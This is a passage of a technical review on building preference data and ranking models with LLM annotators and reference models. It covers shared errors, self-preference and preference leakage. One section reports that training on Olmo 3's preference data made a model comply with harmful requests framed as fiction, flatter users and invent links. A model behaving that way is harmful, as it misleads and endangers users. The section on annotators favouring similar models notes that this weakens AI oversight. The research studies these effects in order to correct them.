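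The saving is much larger when people annotate. At the 67 cents per label that Lee and colleagues estimated, 10,000 comparisons cost $6,700 and 60,000 cost about $40,000. The fixed pair remains the cheapest option, and often the best, for a developer who trains with DPO and has a suitable family of models. Generating many answers and having an expert judge two of them makes more sense in a specialist field where no such family is reliable, or for training a reward model.

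## Biases that come from which models wrote the answers

With a fixed pair of generators, the label only records which model wrote the answer. A student trained on such pairs may learn to write like the larger model without learning what makes its answers better. Having an annotator read the answers doesn't fully solve this, because annotators tend to favour answers from models that resemble them.

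### Annotators that share a generator's mistakes

An annotator that shares a generator's false belief will accept the generator's wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random picks. On the other, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random picks.

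Individual models then marked the others, each using its own answers as the key. Each annotator overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes they shared. This effect was strongest for models from its own provider. The annotator also underrated more accurate models, because it marked correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

Choosing an annotator from another company only partly avoids shared mistakes. Once the researchers accounted for accuracy and other traits, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 points more often than models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models shared more mistakes, regardless of which company built them. This may be one reason the annotators that Stephan and colleagues tested so often chose a strong generator's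 wrong answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether annotators in general favour models similar to themselves. Their similarity measure works like Cohen's kappa. The observed agreement is how often two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is how often two models that are just as accurate but err independently would agree. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions with four options and are always certain of their answer. Independent models would agree on $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3/3 = 52\%$ of questions. If the two models agree on 76%, their similarity is $(0.76 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52) = 0.5$.

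Goel and colleagues had nine annotators mark free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without the answer key. Annotators marked more answers as right when the model that wrote them was more similar to the annotator, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a capable annotator. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the annotator. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

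These are correlations. Goel and colleagues note that to prove a cause, researchers would have to make one model less similar to another without changing its abilities. Across 130 models, they found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. A stronger annotator therefore makes fewer mistakes, but it may share a larger proportion of them with the strongest generators in the pool.

### A preference for familiar writing

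Many preference labels depend on taste, which matters little when marking answers right or wrong. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models as both generators and annotators. Each annotator compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, and no annotator judged its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues took one family's answers at a time and compared how much different annotators favored them. Measuring how much more often each family's annotator prefers its own family's answers to others would be misleading. Qwen would look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The differences below are calculated from unrounded figures.

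| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's annotator | Support from the other three | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The effect remained after Awuni and colleagues controlled for length, similarity of style and human judgments of quality. Much of it was associated with familiarity. Annotators gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other answers, and accounting for this shrank the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove familiarity is the cause.

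Current models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other models ranked it, by 1.22 places on average. A small part of this gap, roughly 0.15 places, arises because the other models also moved their own answers up, which pushed the rest down. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 places.

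Annotators don't always favour answers from their own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama annotators favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but the Qwen annotator was 2.8 points harder on Qwen's answers than the other annotators were.

Annotators also have biases that don't depend on whether they are related to the model that wrote the answer. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared how people and four models judged answers to scientific questions. When an answer had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 points with human readers and by 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained for judging. The number of citations had no clear effect on the judgments of Gemma and Qwen, but both strongly preferred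 longer answers. A model that cites heavily would therefore have more of its answers chosen by some annotators than by others.

### When a bias reverses the label

We can add such a bias to the accuracy curve as a fixed bonus $b$ for the generator that the annotator favours. If that generator wrote the better answer, the annotator labels the pair correctly with probability $\sigma(kd + b)$. If it wrote the worse one, the probability is $\sigma(kd - b)$. Awuni and colleagues estimate the family effect at about 0.3 on this scale. With a sharpness of $k = 1$, that gives:

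| Quality gap $d$ | No bias | Favoured generator wrote the better answer | Favoured generator wrote the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 62.2% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 78.6% | 66.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.4% | 93.7% |

The bias makes the worse answer the more likely winner at a gap of 0.2, but changes the accuracy by less than 2 points at a gap of 3. The worse answer is more likely to win whenever the gap is smaller than $b/k$, so a sharper annotator makes this error over a narrower range of gaps. The bonus cancels when both answers come from the same family.

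A test of label accuracy would hardly detect this bias. If the favoured generator wrote the better answer half the time, average accuracy at a gap of 0.2 would be 54.9%, almost the same as without the bias. But the errors would all favour one family's writing style, which the student could then learn.

A large difference in quality between two answers doesn't protect against mistakes that the annotator shares with a model that wrote one of them. If both models have learned the same falsehood, the annotator can prefer a completely wrong answer to a correct one because it doesn't detect the difference.

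### Preference leakage

The same ties can also inflate the finished student's evaluation score, when the model evaluating it is related to the model that produced its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this effect "preference leakage" in their paper *Preference Leakage*.

In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and separate students learned to imitate each set. The three models then compared the students. The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates from that teacher and from the rival's teacher. If the first is 60% and the second 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%. The score is the mean excess for the two students in a comparison. For Mistral 7B students trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's data, it depended on how closely the evaluator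 was related to the data's author:

| Relation to the evaluator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the evaluator's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

There was practically no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the problem varies with the models involved.

The score was much smaller, at 5.2%, in the test most relevant to preference data, where the teachers only labelled pairs of existing answers and the students learned from those labels by DPO. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training method, since learning from comparisons involves less memorising than imitation does. But the teachers were also no longer writing the answers, and a label can pass on far less of a model's style than a full text.

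Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their style but keep the content, the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had a similar effect. The evaluators couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students, so asking a model whether it recognises an answer doesn't guard against leakage. It is safer to evaluate the student with a model from a different family than the annotator and the generators.

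### How a fixed pair gives the label away

A fixed pair of generators introduces bias even when no annotator is involved. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share $p$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $q$. Someone who can see bullet points but can't read the answers tries to guess which answer the size rule marked as chosen. They pick the answer with bullet points, or choose at random if both answers have them or neither does.

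To work out how often the guess is right, let $f_c$ be 1 if the chosen answer has bullet points and 0 if it doesn't, and define $f_r$ in the same way for the rejected answer. The guess is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(f_c - f_r)$$

which is 1 if only the chosen answer has bullet points, 0 if only the rejected one does, and ½ in a tie. Averaging over all pairs replaces $f_c$ with $p$ and $f_r$ with $q$. If $q$ is larger than $p$, the guesser does better by picking the answer without bullet points, so the accuracy is

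$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p - q|}{2}$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller model in 20%, guessing from bullet points alone gets 80% of the labels right. Curci and colleagues derive the formula for this figure by assuming that the two models write independently, but it depends only on the two average rates. With independent models, only the chosen answer has bullet points in 64% of pairs, and 32% are ties. A random guess gets half of the ties right, so the total is $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80$. If the smaller model uses bullet points only where the larger one does, the figures are 60% and 40%, which gives $0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80$.

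More data doesn't help, because the two rates stay the same however many prompts the models answer. Equal overall rates can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of mathematics answers and 20% of chat answers, and the smaller model does the reverse, both use them half the time in a dataset split evenly between the two subjects. But a student can tell mathematics from chat, and within each subject bullet points still predict the label 80% of the time.

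Adding an annotator to a fixed pair weakens the clue but does not remove it. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs that Geng and colleagues had it relabel. If its disagreements were unrelated to bullet points, the accuracy in the example would fall from 80% to 68%.

When the answers come from a varied pool of models, the same model can write the chosen answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another, so its habits partly cancel out. Habits that better models generally share, such as writing longer answers, don't cancel out.

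### Students trained on single pairs

To measure the harm from this bias, Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the answers and an annotator ranked them. They kept the prompts, replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, and applied the size rule. They tried five pairs: two from Qwen3, two from OLMo 2 and one from Gemma 2.

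The table shows each student's average gain in points. The average covers seven benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics, code and knowledge for six students, and four of those benchmarks for OLMo 2 1B.

| Student | Original data | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Average of five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 4.80 | 0.46 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 3.18 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.83 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
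| Qwen1.5 4B | 2.64 | −1.02 | 0.15 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1.14 | −2.99 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | −0.71 | 0.14 |
| Aya 23 8B | 1.77 | 0.76 | – |

The original data did better on average for every student. The difference was nearly 5 points for OLMo 2 1B, the student the data was designed for, which is far too large to be noise. Neither kind of data made much difference for Mistral 7B.

During training, students also learned to rank the chosen answer above the rejected one about 27% more reliably with single pairs, without a matching improvement on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were exploiting style. This is weak evidence by itself, because an annotator's labels contain random errors, whereas the size rule is perfectly consistent and so easier to learn.

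The larger model's answer was longer about 82% of the time in the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the time in the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% for the chosen answers in the original data. Length can't explain all of the poor results, since the two OLMo 2 pairs had no such imbalance and still did badly.

Curci and colleagues therefore tested whether a simple classifier could predict the label from formatting alone. They gave it eleven features of answers to GSM8K questions, such as bold text, numbered lists and a box around the final result. For answers from an OLMo 2 pair, the classifier scored a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time. For a pair of generators picked as an extreme case, it did so 100% of the time. This shows how bad the problem can get, but the test covers only one kind of task, and without the same test on the original data we can't tell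 how much of the problem a varied pool of generators would avoid.

A student could therefore lower its loss by copying format, but nobody has shown that this is why the benchmark gains disappeared. The same explanation would also fit the weak reward model that Melikidze and colleagues got from their fixed Qwen pair.

### Adding more generators

If the bias comes from the fixed habits of particular models, mixing generators should help even without an annotator. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. For each prompt, they drew two models from different tiers and labelled the answer from the higher-tier model as chosen.

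| Student | Average single pair | Seven earlier generators, mixed | Nine generators in tiers | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

Using the nine generators improved three of the four students, but closed at most two fifths of the gap to the original data. Most of the improvement was in following precise instructions, as measured by IFEval, where their scores rose by 6 to 9 points.

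The third column is a cleaner test of variety because it mixes the models that supplied the single pairs. The gains there are at most 0.4 points, so much of the improvement with nine generators may come from using different models, several of them much weaker, rather than from variety itself.

In both mixtures, an answer's label is still linked to the model that wrote it. Each of the seven earlier generators wrote either only chosen answers or only rejected ones. In the tiered data, answers from the middle tier can be chosen or rejected, but the higher-ranked model's answer is chosen in every pair. An annotator that sometimes chooses the lower-ranked model's answer weakens this link, which may explain part of the original data's remaining advantage.

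### Why Geng and colleagues got a different result

Geng and colleagues matched the Tülu 3 data with a single pair, so the two groups' findings seem to contradict each other. Their experiments differed in several ways:

| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Tülu 3 8B, before preference training | OLMo 2 1B, before preference training, and six finished chat models |
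| Generators | Small models of neighbouring sizes, such as Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B | Pairs up to Qwen3 32B and 0.6B |
| Amount of data | About 271,000 prompts | 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each |
| Benchmarks | Eleven, including AlpacaEval 2 | Four or seven, with no open-ended chat |

The choice of generators can't be the whole explanation. Melikidze and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B to prefer Qwen3 32B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's and gained 13.7 points on average. With the same pair of generators, Curci and colleagues' students changed by between −0.14 and 0.67 points. Part of the difference arises because Curci and colleagues didn't include a chat benchmark, while AlpacaEval 2 supplied much of Melikidze and colleagues' gain. But Melikidze and colleagues' gains on their other three benchmarks must still have averaged at least 7 points.

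Training may have hurt small students because even the rejected answers were better than their own. OLMo 2 1B scored 51.9 on GSM8K before training. In two of the pairs, the rejected answers came from the finished OLMo 2 1B Instruct, which scores 67.5, and in another they came from Gemma 2 9B, which scores 79.5. All three pairs made OLMo 2 1B worse, while the two with Qwen3 0.6B improved it slightly. Geng and colleagues also saw harm when both answers came from models much stronger than the student. However, Qwen2 1.5B did best with the OLMo 2 pairs, so this doesn't explain the results for every student.

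The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the student, probably matters too. Curci and colleagues found that ordinary rates often caused severe damage with single pairs, so they also tried rates ten times lower than the lowest they used for the original data. They take this sensitivity as further evidence of a shortcut. But a student trained at a very low rate hardly changes, which could explain some of the gains near zero.

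Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The obvious next test is to train Tülu 3 8B on Curci and colleagues' data with their settings. For now, the evidence for single pairs is good when the student model has 7 or 8 billion parameters and hasn't yet had preference training, but poor for smaller students and finished chat models.

### What Olmo's preference data taught

Chosen and rejected answers can differ systematically in more than style. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, searched for such differences in Dolci, the data used to train Olmo 3. Dolci combines annotated and size-rule pairs.

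In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) passed the answers through a model and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a refusal or a religious topic. They grouped related features, measured which groups were more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and predicted that DPO would strengthen those groups. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how its answers changed, and for 58% when the behaviours were tied to particular kinds of prompts.

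Training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives examples in which the prompt presents such a request as fiction, the chosen answer complies, and the rejected answer refuses. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) confirms that Goodfire traced part of the decline in safety to pairs like these.

The formula for bullet points also applies to refusals. If the model that writes the rejected answers refuses 40% of harmful requests and the stronger model that writes the chosen answers refuses 10%, compliance predicts the label in 65% of those pairs. Using a varied pool of models and an annotator doesn't guarantee better results. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found unintended compliance with harmful requests after training on OLMo 2's data, for which 20 models wrote the answers and GPT-4o graded them. Goodfire's researchers didn't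 test whether the pairs arose from such a difference in refusal rates.

The model also learned behaviors too specific for most benchmarks to detect. It flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although its sycophancy on general tests barely changed. When people asked for help on sensitive subjects, it added more links, nearly all of them invented. It also became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters kill fish by passing gas in a pond.

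The researchers could correct some of this once they knew what to look for. Penalizing an unwanted feature during training made models refuse more harmful requests while keeping much of the improvement in their abilities. This worked fairly consistently on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The narrower behaviours were harder to remove, and only the invented links became less common by a statistically reliable amount. Deleting the fan-fiction pairs didn't fully stop the model from learning to write such stories, probably because the instruction data from the previous training stage contained many more of them.

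## Comparing many models against one reference model

Much of the evidence on pair selection comes from AlpacaEval 2, which compares each student's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's rather than with another student's. How well the benchmark separates two students therefore depends on this reference model.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing every pair of $M$ models on $N$ prompts takes $N \times M(M-1)/2$ judgments, so the number of judgments grows with the square of the number of models. With one reference model, each model needs only $N$ judgments. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a table of results from the first version of ArenaHard, covers 72 models that an annotator compared with an early GPT-4 on 500 prompts. That takes 36,000 judgments, while comparing all pairs would take 1,278,000. Adding a 73rd model would take 500 more judgments with the reference model and 36,000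 more with all pairs.

Developers usually pick a strong reference model. AlpacaEval started with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and moved to GPT-4 Turbo in version 2. The method assumes that the model with the higher win rate against the reference model is better.

### Twenty-two reference models

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the reference model. They used 750 prompts from the second version of ArenaHard: 500 difficult requests, such as software problems and logic puzzles, and 250 creative writing tasks. Five open models served as annotators, each judging pairs of answers on a five-point scale from a clear loss to a clear win.

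Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, so comparing all pairs took 173,250 judgments per annotator and 866,250 in total. The researchers used these judgments to simulate comparing models against a single reference model, which requires fewer judgments. They picked one model as the reference, kept only the comparisons that involved it, and ranked the models from those alone. They did this for all 22 models and checked how closely each ranking matched the same annotator's all-pairs ranking.

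The measure of agreement is Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.957 means 5 of the 231 pairs are reversed, and 0.818 means 21 are. The table shows six of the reference models, with one column per annotator.

| Reference model | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 8B |
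|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.948 | 0.939 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.913 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.957 | 0.931 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.896 | 0.835 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.922 | 0.905 | 0.827 | 0.835 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.662 | 0.766 | 0.801 | 0.818 |

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model in the group but the worst reference model under all five annotators. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted the correlation against the reference model's rank, they found an inverted U, with the highest correlations for mid-ranked reference models and the lowest for those at the top and bottom.

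The evidence against weak reference models is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked near the bottom with DeepSeek-V3 as the annotator, did poorly as a reference with three annotators but reasonably well with the two GPT-OSS models. The annotators also ranked the models differently, so a model at the bottom of one annotator's ranking may be nearer the middle of another's.

A smaller test used AlpacaEval's prompts, 11 mostly older models and DeepSeek-V3 as the annotator. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best reference models, at 0.964. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, probably the one AlpacaEval 2 uses, scored only 0.782. The much weaker Falcon 40B came last at 0.600, which supports the inverted U at the weak-model end.

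The all-pairs rankings also differed from the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, with correlations between 0.333 and 0.514 depending on the annotator. With DeepSeek-V3 as the annotator, the ranking that used only Qwen3 32B as a reference was closer to the human one than the all-pairs ranking was (0.581 against 0.495). But o3 was again the worst reference model with every annotator.

### Why a very strong reference model wastes prompts

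If two models both lose to the reference model on a prompt, the result doesn't show which of them is better. Suppose the reference model beats a share $p$ of the other models on a prompt, and we draw two of those models at random. The chance that one lost and the other won is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

| Share beaten by the reference model | Share of model pairs told apart |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
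| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

The formula is symmetric, so a reference model that loses to 90% of the others is as uninformative as one that beats 90%.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a reference model with an average win rate near 50% can still be a poor choice. If it beat every model on half of the prompts and lost to every model on the other half, its average win rate would be 50%, but comparisons against it would not distinguish any of the models. Comparisons against Gemma 3 27B were more informative because the number of models that beat it varied widely from prompt to prompt. If every share of models beating the reference, from 0 to 100%, were equally common across prompts, the formula would average one third.

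No other model beat the reference model, o3, on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If we count only wins over o3, those prompts don't help rank the other models. Each of the remaining 250 prompts can distinguish at most about half of the model pairs, so the average over all 750 is at most roughly 17%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues report a higher figure for o3. They call a comparison informative if two models get different verdicts against the reference model. By this measure, 45% of o3's comparisons were informative, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the highest of the 22. These figures can exceed 50% because there are five possible verdicts, so two losing models still differ if one lost clearly and the other slightly. However, the researchers' rankings use only wins, ties and losses, so the 45% overstates how much of o3's data went into its ranking.

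Informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well the reference models reproduced the all-pairs ranking.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose one model does better than another on a share $w$ of the informative prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluation needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w - 0.5}\right)^2$$

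informative prompts. The constant 1.645 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.842 the chance of detection. For $w = 0.55$ the result is 617. Dividing by the informative share gives the total number of prompts:

| Better model's win rate | Informative prompts | Total with o3 Mini | Total with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

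ArenaHard's 750 prompts are therefore too few to detect a 55% win rate, even with the best reference model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried a test that uses the size of each win. With 54% of comparisons informative, it needed 930 prompts instead of 1,143, still more than the benchmark has. These figures are for a single pair of models. A leaderboard of 22 models has 231 pairs, so some false positives are likely unless the test is stricter.

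Comparing the two models directly is much cheaper. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate in the table is the same one that a direct comparison would give. If the hidden scores of the two models and the reference model are $a$, $b$ and $r$, and the verdicts are independent, then the share of informative prompts on which the first model does better is

$$\frac{e^{a}e^{r}}{e^{a}e^{r} + e^{r}e^{b}} = \sigma(a-b)$$

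The reference model's score cancels out, so it affects how many prompts contribute to the result but not the expected result itself. Without ties, a direct comparison needs 617 judgments to detect a 55% win rate. Comparing both models with o3 instead takes 1,372 prompts with two judgments each, or 2,744 judgments in total. This makes sense only when the same judgments also help to rank many other models.

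This affects many of the student scores on AlpacaEval 2. The students in Lambert and colleagues' annotator test won about 20% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo. With $p = 0.8$, at most 32% of the 805 prompts, or about 258, would distinguish two such students. That is enough to detect a 60% win rate between them but far too few to detect one of 55%. AlpacaEval 2 recovers some of the lost information by using the annotator's probabilities instead of its verdicts. Still, comparing the students' answers directly is a better way to find out which of two annotators produced the better student.

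### When more prompts don't help

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the rankings with the human ranking using 50 to 750 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the annotator, the all-pairs ranking agreed with the human ranking about as well with few prompts as with many. Rankings based on a single reference model improved steadily on average as prompts were added and matched the all-pairs ranking at around 600, but the ranking based on o3 remained far behind.

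A strong reference model might catch up if many more prompts are used, but it can also rank models in the wrong order regardless of the number of prompts. For example, if model A writes brilliant answers to 40% of prompts and poor ones to the rest, while model B always writes good answers, B beats A on 60% of prompts. A strong reference model that loses only to brilliant answers would lose to A 40% of the time and never to B. A weak reference model that beats only poor answers would also lose to A 40% of the time, but it would always lose to B.

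Every verdict in this example is correct, so neither a better annotator nor more data would change the result. Comparison against a strong reference model favors models that occasionally give excellent answers, while a weak reference favors those that never give bad ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test whether this happened with o3.

Using several reference models helps, but less than avoiding a bad one. Rankings based on a single randomly chosen reference model had an average correlation of about 0.92 with DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.82 when o3 was the reference. Replacing o3 with an average reference model therefore raises the correlation by about 0.10, while adding more reference models to a random one can raise it by at most about 0.08.

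### The reference model or the annotator

Developers put much more effort into choosing an annotator than into choosing a reference model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much each choice affects agreement with the human ranking. Among the five annotators' all-pairs rankings, agreement differed by 0.181 between the best and the worst. For a fixed annotator, it differed by 0.181 to 0.305 between the best and the worst reference model.

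The paper's summary table and detailed results disagree on these numbers. The second range comes from the summary table, but the detailed results imply a range of 0.162 to 0.295. For DeepSeek-V3, the summary table gives 0.562 for the best reference model and 0.371 for the worst, while the detailed results give 0.581 and 0.324. Both support the same conclusion, but the exact values are uncertain.

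The comparison also exaggerates the effect of the reference model, because the gap between best and worst tends to be wider among 22 reference models than among five annotators. Standard deviations calculated from the detailed results give a fairer comparison. They are 0.04 to 0.07 across reference models and about 0.07 across annotators. Leaving out o3 also shrinks the gap between the best and worst reference models to 0.13–0.20.

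The choice of reference model seems to matter about as much as the choice of annotator, which is surprising given how little attention the reference model gets. Developers can also change the reference model for free before the evaluation starts, whereas a better annotator may cost more per judgment. The two effects seem to add up, since a bad reference model did harm with both strong and weak annotators.

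### Preferences that run in circles

Any ranking through a reference model relies on transitivity, meaning that if answer A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Annotators sometimes violate this, and in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often they do so on AlpacaEval's prompts. They had each annotator judge every pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the results. The table shows the share of prompts with a circular preference for four groups of three models.

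| Strength of the three models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Top two close, third clearly weaker | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Top one clearly stronger, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

An annotator that tossed a fair coin for each of the three comparisons would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. GPT-3.5 Turbo did barely better. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its three preferences changed with the order of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo produced far fewer circles, and it produced them most often when the three models were closely matched.

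GPT-4 Turbo also produced some circular preferences on prompts where swapping the answers changed none of its preferences, so sensitivity to order isn't the only cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model weighs several criteria. For example, three answers might rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on detail. An annotator that prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though it judges each criterion consistently.

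GPT-4 Turbo produced 17 to 44% fewer circles when it judged each pair in both orders than when it saw the answers in a random order. A checklist of criteria helped slightly. Letting the annotator reason first made it less sensitive to order but led to more circles. Allowing ties also led to more circles. Both annotators date from 2023, so current ones may do better.

Circles mostly disappear when the results are averaged over all prompts. When GPT-4 Turbo compared 20 models, its average preferences contained no circles, only small inconsistencies. For example, its own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's answers beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's answers should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but they won 72% of the time.

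Even so, only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever of the 20 served as the reference model, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Xu and colleagues attribute this to circular preferences, but other causes could contribute just as much. With 805 prompts, chance alone moves a win rate by one or two points, which is enough to swap models with similar win rates. Models whose performance varies across prompts can also change rank without circular preferences.

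Ranking the 20 models from all pairs, instead of against one reference model, brought a modest improvement. With AlpacaEval's correction for answer length, the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.821 to 0.863, meaning that the number of model pairs in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. The length correction had a much larger effect and had already reduced that number from 35 to 17.

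Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that works like a binary search. Each new model is matched against models close to its current estimated strength, and the estimate improves after each round. On a leaderboard of $M$ models, a new model then needs about $\log_2 M$ opponents instead of all $M$, or 7 instead of 72. This gave nearly the same agreement with the human ranking as comparing all pairs.

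### How the rest of the evaluation matters

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, varied the other parts of the evaluation. They ranked 18 models with 12 annotators on the prompts from AlpacaEval and the first ArenaHard, then compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking from July 2024. ArenaHard's prompts usually gave better rankings than AlpacaEval's. The table shows the rank correlation with the human ranking for four of the annotators on ArenaHard. (It uses Spearman's correlation, which tends to be higher than Kendall's.)

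| Annotator | Separate scores, averaged | All pairs | One reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.928 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.686 | 0.934 | 0.899 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.674 | 0.744 | 0.737 |

The reference model was the same early GPT-4 that ArenaHard used. Comparing each model only against it worked almost as well as comparing all pairs and needed only a small fraction of the judgments. Strong annotators did at least as well when they scored each answer separately, which needs no reference model. The weaker annotators needed to see two answers side by side. When they scored answers separately, they often gave every answer nearly the same score, so their average scores hardly distinguished the models.

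When GPT-4o chose among five verdicts instead of two, its all-pairs correlation fell from 0.884 to 0.662 on AlpacaEval's prompts and from 0.944 to 0.922 on ArenaHard's. The method counted a clear win three times as heavily as a slight one, which may have caused the drop. The result still raises doubts about how much useful information there is in the difference between a clear and a slight loss to o3.

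For a fixed number of judgments, using more prompts with fewer comparisons per prompt gave better rankings. This is a good argument for using a reference model, which lets a developer cover many more prompts with the same number of judgments.

Gao and colleagues also tried each of the 18 models as the reference model. With most of the strong annotators, the ranking got worse as the reference model got stronger. Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead found an inverted U, with worse rankings when the reference model was either very weak or very strong. The results may differ because the weakest models Gao and colleagues used were not weak enough to worsen the ranking. The evidence against using the strongest model as the reference is therefore firmer than the evidence against using a weak one.

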